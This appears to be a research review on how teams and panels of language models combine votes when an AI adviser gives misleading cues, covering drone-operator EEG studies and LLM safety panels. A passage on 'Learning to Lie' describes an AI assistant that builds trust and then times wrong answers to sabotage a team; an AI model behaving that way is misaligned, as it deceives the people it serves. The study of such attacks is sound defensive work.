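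Although this method needs no correct answers, it still depends on the AI making errors. For a two-option task, the expected score of an independent worker with accuracy *p*, compared with others of the same accuracy, works out as

$$2a(1-a)(2p-1)^2$$

where *a* is the AI's accuracy. For a worker who is 80% accurate, this is 0.065 if the AI is 90% accurate but only 0.007 if it is 99% accurate. A copier scores zero in both cases. When the AI is almost always right, its answers already explain nearly all the agreement between careful workers, so it takes far more data to tell them from copiers.

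Other models allow for workers who collude on wrong answers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, by Kleindessner and Awasthi, lets almost half of the workers collude perfectly, with any pattern of errors. The remaining workers must err independently and at the same rate on every task. This model would cover the two copiers in a team of five, but not a team in which most members follow the AI.

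Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) made several standard methods of combining labels more accurate on real data by first removing workers with unusual answer patterns (*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*). Removing outliers could backfire when a team shares an AI adviser, because if most members copy it, the outliers are the members who judge independently. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* warns that advanced methods that estimate all the answers together can perform extremely poorly when some workers are hostile.

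It may be more practical to model the correlations between members directly. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) presents a model that does this, and the model had the highest average accuracy of the ten methods compared on 17 real datasets. The datasets predate today's AI advisers, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle widespread copying from an AI.

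If a team does have correct answers, it can estimate everyone's weights at once using a regression, a statistical method that measures what each member adds beyond the others. In the five-person example, the regression would treat the two copiers as one source and give them a combined weight of about 2.20 instead of 4.39. Douven fitted such a regression to 15 language models, using 160 older questions. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were and hardly at all with its accuracy.

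On 94 newer questions, the regression had an average squared error of 0.241, clearly better than the 0.313 for a plain average of the models' forecasts but only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. The method also needs a record of the same members answering the same questions. In the five-person team, the corrected weights would change the team's answer only when the three independent members all oppose the AI, which happens on only about six of every 100 questions.

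### Teams that assign influence themselves

People also adjust each other's influence without a formula. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied how well this protects a team from an AI that turns against it. Seventy-five university students formed 25 teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the AI. The team's score was the number of points its members had given to whoever was right. Everyone saw the correct answer at the end of the round.

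In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time and did not try to mislead anyone. In the last 15, it timed its wrong answers to lower the team's score. The researchers compared two versions of this attacker. One predicted the students' trust with a model from psychology and faced 12 teams, and the other used a machine-learning model and faced 13.

Average scores fell under both attackers, but the fall was statistically significant only for the machine-learning version (*p* < 0.01), not the psychological one (*p* = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was also significant (*p* < 0.05). With so few teams, the nonsignificant result doesn't show that the psychological version was harmless. No team played all 25 rounds without an attack, so fatigue could explain part of the decline. Harder questions probably didn't contribute, because teams chose a similar mix of difficulty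 levels before and during the attack.

Under the machine-learning attacker, the students gave fewer points to the AI's answers as the rounds went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done significant damage. The teams did not learn to give more points to their best player or fewer to their worst. The researchers suggest that people may be slow to judge each other, or that the players were too similar in skill to tell apart.

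A fixed formula could be just as slow. Suppose that an AI votes on two-option questions and has been right on eight of its first ten. If its weight is the log-odds of its whole record, the weight will stay positive through five consecutive errors and reach zero only after the sixth. A good early record thus gives a deceptive AI influence to use later. With enough data, the formula would at least reflect small differences between human members that the students seem to have missed.

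The students had two advantages over a team whose members secretly copy an AI. They learned the correct answer after every round, whereas in many real tasks feedback is late or ambiguous. They could also take influence away from the AI directly, because it had its own share of the points. If the AI's answers reached the team only through members who copied them, the team would have to lower the weights of colleagues who appear to have excellent records.

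The students in *Learning to Lie* could assign points however they liked, so the study did not test performance weighting. For example, they gave the AI more influence on harder questions, whereas a weight based on overall accuracy would be the same for every question.

No published experiment appears to directly test weights based on past accuracy when human team members see misleading AI cues. The drone study by Baker and colleagues came close. It compared majority voting with weights based on confidence, response time and brain activity, but not past accuracy, and used each team's best individual only as a benchmark. The later drone study, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, doesn't report weights based on past accuracy either.

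The existing drone data could probably fill this gap, because each operator judged about 300 objects. Researchers could estimate the operators' weights from some of the trials and apply them to the rest. They could also measure how much it harms the team to base weights on past accuracy borrowed from the AI, by estimating the weights once from trials with correct cues only and once from a mixture of trials with correct and misleading cues.

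## A direct test with drone operators

In their drone experiment, Baker and colleagues applied majority voting and confidence weighting to the same human answers. They scored the results separately for objects that an AI had labeled correctly and those it had labeled incorrectly.

### The task

Seventeen people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying over sparse countryside. The drone reached a new object every 300 meters, and the operator had 2.5 seconds to answer once the AI's marker appeared. The marker turned white for the last half second as a warning, and late answers counted as misses. The researchers told the operators beforehand that the AI was there to help but was not perfect, and that they should judge for themselves.

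Each operator judged 50 objects, 20 of them targets, in each of six blocks. Three blocks had midday light, and in the other three the researchers halved the light and lowered the sun to imitate night. The results below come from these poor-light blocks, where the operators had more reason to rely on the AI.

Since all 17 operators judged the same objects, the researchers could form every possible team from them, which gave 136 teams of two, 2,380 of four, 12,376 of six and 24,310 of eight. They broke tied majority votes at random. In confidence weighting, each vote counted in proportion to the operator's confidence rating, so a vote rated 80 counted twice as much as one rated 40.

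### Teams of eight in poor light

Baker and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 and revised it in December. The table gives the revised figures.

| Who decides | Objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of eight | AI right | 99.0% |
| Majority of eight | AI wrong | 42.6% |
| Majority of eight | All | 89.4% |
| Eight members, weighted by confidence | AI wrong | 54.4% |
| Average individual | AI wrong | 43.5% |
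| Best individual in each team | AI wrong | 82.6% |

The three majority-vote figures imply that the AI mislabeled about 17% of the objects, because 99.0% and 42.6% average out to 89.4% only at that error rate. If this inference from rounded numbers is right, about 26 of the 150 poor-light objects had a misleading marker, and those objects produced roughly nine in ten of the majority's mistakes.

Most of the AI's markers were evidently right. Although the paper calls the AI deceptive, the experiment is therefore closer to a test of an unreliable AI than of a deceiver who builds up trust and then exploits it.

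The study had no condition without AI, so it can't show directly how accurate the operators would have been alone. *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough estimate. In that later experiment, 23 people did the same kind of task, apparently without AI labels, and were right 77.6% of the time in poor light and 93.8% in daylight. If the earlier operators would also have been right 77.6% of the time alone, their 43.5% accuracy after misleading markers implies a follow rate of about 44%, which is above the 36% at which larger teams start to do worse. Team accuracy on the AI's errors did fall as teams grew, from 46.5% for pairs to 42.6% for teams of eight.

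### How much the vote itself contributed

On objects the AI got wrong, a majority vote of eight operators was about as accurate as a single operator, so most of the loss in accuracy happened before the vote. In the original version of the paper, voting appeared to cut accuracy on these objects almost in half, from 84.4% for the average individual to 44.0% for the majority.

Those two figures can't both describe the same objects. When a majority of eight is wrong, at most three members are right. If three were right on 56% of the objects and all eight were right on the rest, individual accuracy would still average only about 65%. The 84.4% probably included objects that the AI had labeled correctly, because it nearly matched the 84.5% individual accuracy over all poor-light objects. The revised 43.5% is the figure to compare with the majority's 42.6%.

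### Whether the same markers fooled everyone

If eight members were each right 43.5% of the time, independently, their majority would be right only about 36% of the time. The actual teams did better, which suggests that some misleading markers fooled more people than others. Suppose 84% of operators were right on 43% of these objects, and only 13% were right on the rest. The average individual would then score 43.5% and a majority of eight about 42.8%, close to what the researchers found. In that case, a larger team would do little to improve results on the objects that fooled most people or to worsen them on the others.

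The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy figures for pairs are inconsistent with the voting rule. When two people vote and a random choice settles ties, the pair's accuracy must equal its members' average, but pairs scored 46.5%, three points more than the average individual. The researchers may have left out different trials in the two calculations, or settled some ties differently.

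A difference of three percentage points is enough to change the conclusion. If eight independent members were each right 46.5% of the time, their majority accuracy would be 42.4%, almost exactly the reported figure, and there would be no sign that some markers fooled more people than others. The original version supports the other reading, that some markers did fool more people. Its pairs scored 44.4% on the AI's errors. Eight independent members with that accuracy would have a majority accuracy of 38%, but the original version reported 44.0%.

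Some objects also seem to have been hard for reasons unrelated to the AI. In the original version, pairs were right on 91.7% of the objects that the AI labeled correctly, and teams of eight were right on 99.4%. If members' errors had been independent, the teams would have been right on about 99.9%. The teams' errors were rare, but four or five times as common as they would have been with independent errors.

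### The operators who resisted

The best individual in each team was right on 82.6% of the AI's errors, nearly twice the average. Luck explains only part of this gap. If all operators had been equally good and had judged 26 such objects, the best of eight would typically have scored about 57%. Some operators must have been much better than others at resisting a wrong marker.

Very few operators may have been highly resistant. If only three of the 17 were, 88% of all possible teams of eight would include at least one. But one resistant vote is seldom enough to correct a team's decision when most of the other seven members have followed the marker.

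A team also could not reach 82.6% just by appointing a leader, because the researchers identified the best member from the scored answers.

### What confidence added

Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy on the objects the AI got wrong from 42.6% to 54.4%. Operators who were right about these objects must therefore have tended to be more confident than those who were wrong, even though the right answer went against the marker. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.19 between confidence and being right. Since the weighting helped, operators seem to have kept some ability to judge their own answers, although Baker and colleagues describe a collapse in that ability.

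The gain was too small to make the team reliable. When 43.5% of members are right, a large team will usually choose correctly only if those members' average weight is at least about 1.3 times that of the members who are wrong. The operators' ratings seem to have reached that ratio on only about half of the objects.

The experiment did not test log-odds weights, which would have given very sure operators far more power. Under its proportional weights, an operator who reports 95 can't outvote two colleagues who report 60. The rating scale ran from "not confident" to "very confident", so a rating of 60 didn't necessarily mean a 60% chance of being right. Log-odds weights might have rescued more of the teams if the resisters were occasionally very sure, but they might also have done worse, since they would give just as much power to an operator who was very sure of a wrong marker.

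Confidence was much more useful in the follow-up experiment. Baker and colleagues looked only at objects on which a simulated team's votes were tied or nearly tied, where weights can most easily change the outcome. In poor light, teams of 16 using confidence weighting were right on 99.4% of these objects. Ties among 16 people are rare, so this figure may be based on only a few objects. Still, it suggests that people doing this task can judge their own accuracy well when nothing misleads them, even in poor light.

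### Weighting votes by response time

Confidence ratings take time and require honest answers. Response-time weighting avoids both problems by giving more weight to members who answer faster. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, used this method because people usually answer more slowly when they are less sure. Ten observers saw two sets of three shapes, each for about a tenth of a second or less, and decided whether the sets were identical. The researchers combined the answers of people who had never communicated, as the drone researchers later did. They found that counting only the fastest members' answers could be more accurate than counting the whole group's.

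Speed is a weaker guide to accuracy than stated confidence. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, analyzed 29 pairs of men who judged which of two brief displays contained a pattern with slightly higher contrast. Taking the more confident member's answer worked significantly better than taking the faster member's answer, although faster answers tended to be more confident. Always taking the faster member's answer beat the better member in only five pairs.

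In the drone follow-up, faster answers were more accurate overall. But on tied votes, where a team most needs help, correct answers were slower than wrong ones, averaging 1.55 seconds against 1.47. Weighting votes by response time therefore did poorly on those objects, and it did worse as teams grew. The likely reason is that hard objects take longer to judge correctly, so members who answer them quickly have missed something.

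A misleading marker could produce the same reversal. An operator who copies the marker can answer at once without studying the object, while one who notices a conflict has to resolve it first. Response-time weighting would then favor the copiers. In the original version of the 2025 paper, this rule was right 89.3% of the time for teams of eight across all poor-light objects, compared with 89.7% for a majority vote. Because the AI was right on most of those objects, these results are weak evidence of whether faster answers should get more weight when the AI is wrong.

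### An instant AI and a delayed one

When an AI cue appears could affect how many people follow it. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, published in May 2026, compared two AIs in the poor-light version of the drone task. One labeled each object immediately, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to color the marker but was right more often. The team figures use response-time weighting.

| | Instant AI (right 78% of the time) | Delayed AI (right 90% of the time) |
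|---|---|---|
| Average individual, AI right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Average individual, AI wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Team of eight, AI right | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Team of eight, AI wrong | 74.1% | 100.0% |

The paper attributes the difference to timing. On this account, an instant label leads people to comply before they have looked properly, while a delayed label appears after they have formed an impression. If the label conflicts with that impression, it slows them down but does not always change their minds.

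The design can't establish this, because the two AIs differed in both speed and reliability. Operators followed the instant AI about 37% of the time and the delayed one about 29%, according to the formula used throughout. The delay is a plausible cause, since people might be expected to rely more on the delayed AI, which was right more often. But the same calculation implies that the operators' own accuracy was about 80% with the instant AI and 86% with the delayed one, although the light was equally poor. Either people looked more carefully while they waited for a label, or the formula fits these data only roughly.

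A simpler explanation is that many operators answered before the delayed label appeared. People in the follow-up experiment took 1.4 seconds on average to answer in poor light, so a label that arrives after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds will often come too late. The AI could not have influenced those answers. They would also be among the fastest, so response-time weighting would give them the most influence and unintentionally filter out the AI's influence. Researchers could check this by separately scoring the answers given before and after the marker changed color.

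Something like this is needed to explain why the teams did far better than their members' individual accuracy would suggest. If eight independent members are each right 61.1% of the time, their majority should be right about 73% of the time, but the observed team accuracy was 100%. With the instant AI, individual accuracy of 50.2% predicts a team accuracy of about 50%, but the observed figure was 74.1%.

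The 100% is especially hard to explain. With equal votes, all 24,310 teams are certain to be right about an object only if at least 14 of the 17 operators are, because four wrong operators would make up half of some teams and tie the vote. But after misleading labels from the delayed AI, only about ten of the 17 were right on average. The response-time weights would have had to correct virtually every team in which the wrong answers were tied or ahead. Missed responses may be part of the explanation, if they counted as errors in the individual scores but not as votes in the teams.

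Smaller teams did less well. With the delayed AI, teams of four correctly labeled 85.9% of the objects the AI got wrong. A 90% reliable AI would have mislabeled only about 15 of the 150 objects in its three blocks, so two or three unusually hard objects could change these percentages considerably.

### How far to trust simulated teams

The operators in these teams never met. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* defends this method because remote operators often contribute to a joint result without any contact. The method is a fair model of such teams but is less suitable for a crew that can talk. Bang and colleagues compared real pairs with the rule of always taking the more confident member's answer. The pairs did as well as the rule when their members were about equally skilled and better when they differed in skill, apparently because people learned how far to trust each other's confidence.

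Discussion might help a team misled by an AI, since one member could point out a detail that contradicts the marker. It might also backfire, as it did on the misleading questions in Koriat's experiments.

The large number of simulated teams also makes the results look more certain than they are. The timing paper says its 11.7 million simulated decisions provide "a high degree of statistical confidence", but all of those decisions reuse the answers of 17 people. Each operator belongs to 11,440 of the 24,310 teams of eight, and two teams picked at random share almost four members on average.

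In the 2025 study, the results for the AI's errors come from about 26 objects and 17 people, or roughly 440 button presses. Confidence weighting beat majority voting by about 12 percentage points, which is equivalent to about three objects. Yet when the researchers compared majority voting with a rule based on brain activity, they treated more than seven million simulated decisions as separate observations and reported a *t* value of 599. A value of about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance. A sounder test would measure how much the results change when some of the operators or objects are left out.

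The timing study may not be an independent replication either. Both papers report 20 people recruited, three excluded, ten women among the remaining 17, and a mean age of 24.2 (SD 5.04). The same people may have taken part in both experiments, or the second paper may have reused the first paper's description. The second paper's procedure section still describes blocks alternating between good and poor light, while its design section describes every block as poorly lit, so it is hard to be sure what each operator did and in which order.

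Outside researchers can't easily settle these questions because the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which funded the work, restricts the data. To get them, people have to ask the researchers and sign a data sharing agreement. The most useful release would be a table of each operator's answer, confidence and response time for every object, along with the AI's label. It would show how many operators each misleading marker fooled, and whether those who resisted one marker also resisted the next.

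## Weighting votes by brain activity

An operator who follows a misleading marker may still have seen the object correctly. If so, the operator's brain activity might contain information missing from the button press and the confidence rating. Neural weighting is meant to recover that information by basing the vote partly or entirely on estimates computed from members' brain activity.

A collaborative brain-computer interface combines several people's brain signals. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. These signals are so noisy that one person's recording on one question provides little information. Researchers hope the noise averages out across a team, as independent mistakes do in a majority vote.

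Brain activity can be free of the AI's influence only if the misleading cue changes people's decisions without changing their perception. The drone task is a hard test of this because the marker and the object appear together, and the recording contains the brain's response to both.

### From scalp recording to vote weight

In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017), participants saw pictures of penguins in an arctic landscape for a quarter of a second each and decided whether there was also a polar bear, while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers took two 1.5-second stretches from the recording for each picture. One began when the picture appeared, and the other ran from one second before the response to half a second after it.

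Each stretch contained 3,072 voltage values, far too many to learn from with only a few hundred answers per person. A statistical filter therefore combined the electrodes' voltages into a single signal whose strength differed as much as possible between right and wrong answers. The signal's strength in each stretch and the response time gave three numbers per answer.

A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) used these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on 288 answers and tested it on the other 32. They did this ten times, with a different 32 each time, so every answer was tested once. A classifier tested this way can't score well just by memorizing its training examples.

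The estimated probability became the weight of the person's vote. If one member says "bear" with a weight of 0.9 and two say "no bear" with weights of 0.4 each, the team answers "bear" by 0.9 to 0.8.

Researchers can also average everyone's raw signals or feed them all into one classifier. According to the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a vote among separate classifiers often works best, especially if it uses their scores and not just their yes-or-no outputs.

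### Weighting people's own answers

Poli and colleagues had tested an earlier version in their 2014 experiment on matching shapes. In groups of eight, neural weighting lowered the error rate from 4.31% to 3.67%, which is one or two fewer mistakes in 224 questions. Even-sized groups gained most, because their majority votes can tie and the neural weights broke ties better than a coin toss. In groups of three, neural weighting was slightly worse than majority voting, and the difference was statistically significant.

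The method later worked on a harder task. In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli (2019) asked ten people to look for a particular face in crowd scenes shown for 0.3 seconds each. Neural weighting beat majority voting at every group size from two to nine, and adding a face-recognition AI as an extra voter improved the results further at each size. The participants never saw the AI's answers, so its errors could not mislead them.

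In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) then built a system that can give a group answer at any time after the first vote, with answers that improve the longer the group waits.

The 2014, 2017 and 2019 experiments used brain activity to weight each person's answer, not to change it. If every member repeats the AI's error, no set of positive weights can correct the group's answer. In the 2025 drone study, right answers needed an average weight about 1.3 times that of wrong ones to overcome a misleading marker.

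The earlier systems did not quite reach that ratio. The median weight of a right answer was 1.23 times that of a wrong one in the shape-matching experiment and 1.14 times in the face-recognition experiment. Medians are only a rough guide, but they suggest that weights like these would often fail to correct a misled team's decision.

The face-recognition results show a similar limit, even though there was no misleading cue. In 39% of the pictures that contained the target face, most people missed it. Larger groups found it only about as often as an average individual, who found it 57% of the time.

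### When stated confidence stops working

The penguin study also provides early evidence that brain signals can be useful when stated confidence is not. In one experiment, seven pairs did the task at the same time, and after each answer they saw their partner's answer and confidence. Their stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.052), although it did clearly among people working alone. The classifier's estimates still differed between right and wrong answers.

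Valeriani and colleagues combined these pairs into groups of four to ten. Weighting votes by stated confidence was significantly worse than majority voting, while weighting by the classifier's estimates was significantly better. A version that used only brain signals, without response times, did almost as well.

An AI cue might distort confidence much as a partner's answers did. But the partner evidently affected brain activity too, although the signals remained useful. Brain responses were generally weaker in pairs than in people working alone, and the difference in brain activity between right and wrong answers disappeared around the time people answered.

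The recordings also continued for half a second after the response. People's brains often react to a mistake within a tenth of a second of making it, so the classifier may have detected this reaction as well as doubt before the answer. The reaction can help weight a vote, but it does not show what the person saw before responding.

### A neural vote on the AI's errors

In the 2025 drone study, Baker and colleagues used only the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after it, a period that usually ended before the operator answered. Besides weighting people's answers, they tested a purely neural vote, which replaced each member's button press with a label predicted from that member's brain activity.

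On the objects the AI had mislabeled in poor light, the neural vote was right 60.7% of the time with two members and 68.3% with eight. The accuracy of majority voting fell from 46.5% to 42.6% over the same team sizes. Confidence weighting reached 54.4% with eight members. Two mixed rules, which gave equal weight to members' own answers and their neural labels, scored 63.2% and 59.7%.

The improvement with team size suggests that the neural labels did not all fail on the same objects. If each label were right 60.7% of the time and their errors were independent, a vote among eight would be right about 72% of the time, which is not far above the actual figure.

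However, a rule that uses no brain data would come close to these results. Since 60% of the objects were not targets, a team that called everything a non-target would be right on 60% of the AI's errors if the AI mislabeled targets and non-targets at the same rate. The neural vote of eight beat this by about two objects out of roughly 26. But it fell well short of the best individual in each team, at 82.6%, although Baker and colleagues had predicted that it would do better.

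A team that switched to the neural vote would also have to use it when the AI was right, unless the team could tell when the AI was wrong. The switch would raise accuracy by about 26 percentage points on the 17% of objects that the AI mislabeled. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if it lowered accuracy by less than about five points on the other 83%, where majority voting was right 99.0% of the time. In the original version of the paper, the neural vote was right on only 89.3% of those objects.

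### What the 2025 classifier measured

The original version reported that the neural vote was right on 98% of the AI's errors, 30 percentage points more than the revised version reported. In the original, the neural vote was also more accurate when the AI was wrong than when the AI was right. This is odd, because a signal unaffected by the AI should be about equally accurate in both cases.

The training method may explain this result. Baker and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which meant discarding most of the right ones because wrong answers were rarer. They then applied the classifier to all of the operator's trials, apparently including those it was trained on. Operators made many more mistakes when the AI was wrong, so the training data would have included a larger share of those trials than of the others. Memorization could therefore have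 raised the classifier's score most on the objects the AI got wrong.

The revised version also leaves a mismatch between the classifier and the neural vote. The methods describe a classifier that predicts whether the operator's answer is correct, but the neural vote needs a label of "target" or "non-target". The researchers could have converted the predictions by keeping the answers that the classifier judged correct and reversing the others, but the neural vote would then still depend on the button presses it was supposed to replace. If they instead trained the classifier to recognize targets, the description of the method is wrong.

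The classifier's score, which weighted each neural label, is also hard to interpret. When the AI was wrong, this score correlated negatively with accuracy (*r* = −0.236), while stated confidence had a weak positive correlation. The weighting thus seems to have given more influence to members who were more likely to be wrong. Any useful information must have come from the labels, and counting them equally might have worked better.

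In the original version, where the correlation was close to zero, Baker and colleagues presented the gap between the neural score and stated confidence as evidence that the brain signal was insulated from the AI. But a score can differ from stated confidence without being more accurate. A reliably negative correlation could still be useful, since a high score would then indicate that an operator had probably been misled. To show that the correlation is reliably negative, the researchers would have to predict its direction in advance and confirm it with new data.

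### Choosing the time window afterwards

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* describes a vote that uses neural labels, which classify an operator's brain activity as "target" or "non-target". After misleading markers from the instant AI, an individual's neural label was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the operators' own answers. In teams of eight, a rule that combined neural labels with the operators' answers was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the answers alone, weighted by response time. With the delayed AI, teams of eight had already reached 100% without the combined rule, but it raised the accuracy of teams of four from 85.9% to 92.8%.

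If these figures are sound, they support the idea that the brain retains information that the response does not show. An accuracy of 70.1% suggests that the classifier detected something about the object itself. It was trained only on trials that the operator had answered correctly, so the true label always matched the operator's choice and usually matched the marker's color. The classifier could therefore have learned to detect the planned button press or the marker's color instead. After misleading markers, however, it would have been right only about half the time if it relied on button presses, and nearly always wrong if it relied on color.

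That accuracy is doubtful because of how the researchers selected trials. They divided the session into early, middle and late phases and tried several upper limits on response time, such as 0.8 and 1.2 seconds. For each operator, they then kept the combination of phase and time limit in which the brain signals were "optimally separated".

Choosing the best of many combinations can make even random guesses look accurate. Three phases and five time limits give 15 combinations. If a classifier guesses on 50 trials, its score will typically be about 7 points above or below 50%. The best of 15 independent scores will average about 62%. Real combinations share many trials, which lowers that average, but a strict time limit can raise it by leaving fewer than 50 trials.

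The paper states that the team votes used predictions for trials the classifier had not been trained on. This guards against memorization, but not against bias in the results if the researchers chose the phase and time limit by looking at those same trials. The paper does not describe making that choice on separate data. The selection could also make the comparison uneven if the neural figure covers only the selected trials and the operators' figure covers all of them.

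The reported gain for teams of eight is therefore probably too high, though by how much is unknown. Even if it is accurate, a gain of 7.6 percentage points is only two or three of the roughly 33 objects that the instant AI mislabeled. The paper also gives no result for a vote weighted by stated confidence alone, so it does not show that EEG is better than asking operators how sure they are.

### Tied votes without an AI

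The follow-up experiment of September 2026 compared neural weighting with stated confidence, but its report describes no AI cue. Baker and colleagues had 23 people do the drone task and used a classifier to predict whether each answer was right. They tested the classifier on each person after training it on all the others, which is demanding because brain signals vary from person to person. They left out the last tenth of a second before each response to avoid measuring the movement itself. The most informative electrodes were mainly at the back of the head, near the areas that process vision.

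| | Poor light | Good light |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 77.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers classified correctly | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| Right answers recognized as right | 64.8% | 86% |
| Wrong answers recognized as wrong | 46.3% | 12.3% |

The classifier's 61.4% accuracy in poor light is significantly above 50%, but 50% is too low a benchmark when most answers are right. Labeling answers "right" at random, as often as the classifier did, would be correct about 57% of the time. The classifier's labels therefore gave some information about whether answers were right in poor light, but not much. In good light, they were no better than such random labeling.

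Even weak signals can settle a tied vote if there are enough of them. When votes in poor light were tied or nearly tied, neural weighting was right 57.2% of the time in teams of two and 88.2% in teams of 16. Assuming members' signals are independent, a rough calculation from the table predicts 58% for two members but only 72% for 16. Such close votes are rare, so the 88.2% may depend on a handful of objects on which the classifier happened to do well.

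In good light, neural weighting made decisions on tied votes much worse, with accuracy falling toward 10% as teams grew to eight members. Uninformative weights would have left accuracy near 50%, so these weights must have consistently favored the wrong side. Baker and colleagues explain that people made too few mistakes in good light for the classifier to learn to recognize them. It may have learned to recognize easy decisions instead, and then given little weight to people who had to look harder at a difficult object.

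These failures and successes affect few decisions, since a plain majority of 16 was already right on 94% to 99% of all objects. A team would still need to know the lighting conditions before using the weights, because the method helped in poor light and did harm in good light.

Weighting votes by stated confidence did better than weighting them by brain activity in both conditions. On tied votes, confidence weighting reached 99.4% with 16 members in poor light and 94.3% with eight members in good light. Adding response times to the neural weights did not improve them.

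Baker and colleagues argue that the neural signal has a different advantage, which is that it is available before the operator responds. Their method can't yet work live, because it uses a recording that ends a tenth of a second before the response, and nobody knows in advance when the response will come. A team also can't use an estimate of whether an answer is right to weight a vote until the operator has answered. A faster version could save the time spent on confidence ratings, or prompt a doubtful operator to look again.

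### Confidence after a misleading cue

In the follow-up experiment, confidence weighting settled tied votes in teams of 16 correctly 99.4% of the time. About half the members were right in those ties, and a slight difference in confidence could decide the outcome. In 2025, it was right 54.4% of the time across every object the AI got wrong, judged by teams of eight, where the right answer often started well behind in votes. Because the tests differed this much, the gap between the two figures does not measure how much misleading markers damage people's confidence.

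The follow-up can't show whether people still judge their own accuracy well after a misleading marker, or whether the neural signal would still be informative after one. Only the 2025 study compares neural and confidence weighting on an AI's errors. Neural weighting outperformed confidence weighting by 14 percentage points, or about four objects, but it remains unclear what the classifier used for the neural weighting outputs.

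In a better test, the same operators would see similar objects with correct markers, misleading markers and no markers. The researchers would fix the classifier and its time window before seeing the results, and compare the weights it assigns with the operators' stated confidence on the same votes. They could then see whether a misleading marker weakens the neural signal less than it weakens confidence, and whether the difference is large enough to justify fitting every operator with electrodes.

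## The same rules when the voters are AI models

Developers often combine several language models' answers to the same question, for example to screen unsafe content or to grade other models' work. A panel of models can use the same aggregation rules as a human team, but its members are more likely to be wrong on the same questions, because they were trained on much of the same text and often read the same messages before they vote. Their confidence ratings are also less informative, because a model generates them as text, just as it generates its answer.

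### Mistakes that models already share

Language models can choose the same answers even when no answer is correct. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale accounts for models that favor one letter, so the models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways.

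On real questions, this similarity can lead models to the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Even if each model had been only 70% accurate, the vote would have been right about 95% of the time had their errors been independent. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right.

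When researchers know the average correlation ρ between members' errors, they can estimate how many independent voters a panel of *N* members is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a November study of trading signals, found a correlation of 0.96 among three model votes, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single vote. The majority of three equally accurate independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time.

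Some researchers calculate this number from how often members give the same answer, which can be misleading. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had copies of a model debate difficult multiple-choice questions. By their measure, five copies of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, counted as only 1.02 independent members. But this model was 87.2% accurate alone, so much of the agreement was on right answers. A panel that was always right would get the lowest possible score of 1.

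Using models from different developers does not reliably solve the problem. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models' errors overlapped more than independence would predict, by 10.3 percentage points for models with a common training lineage and 11.6 points for unrelated models. Bertalanič and Fortuna found less agreement in teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. With 30 members, a mixed team was right on 32.0% of hard math problems, compared with 26.4% for a team of Qwen2.5-7B copies. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the mixed team scored 44.5% and the Qwen team 57.9%, probably because the other models were weaker.

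Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. On an open-ended math problem, models that go wrong can give many different numbers, so the right answer can win with a minority of the votes. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong vote goes to the same answer, so the right answer needs a majority. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers per question from one model, Qwen3-235B, and selected the one that other models agreed with most. On all seven benchmarks, this was more accurate than taking Qwen's own most common answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

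### A safety panel that reads a wrong answer

The panels above made mistakes without being misled. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested panels in which every member also reads the same wrong answer. Their August 2026 experiment used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. All six are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

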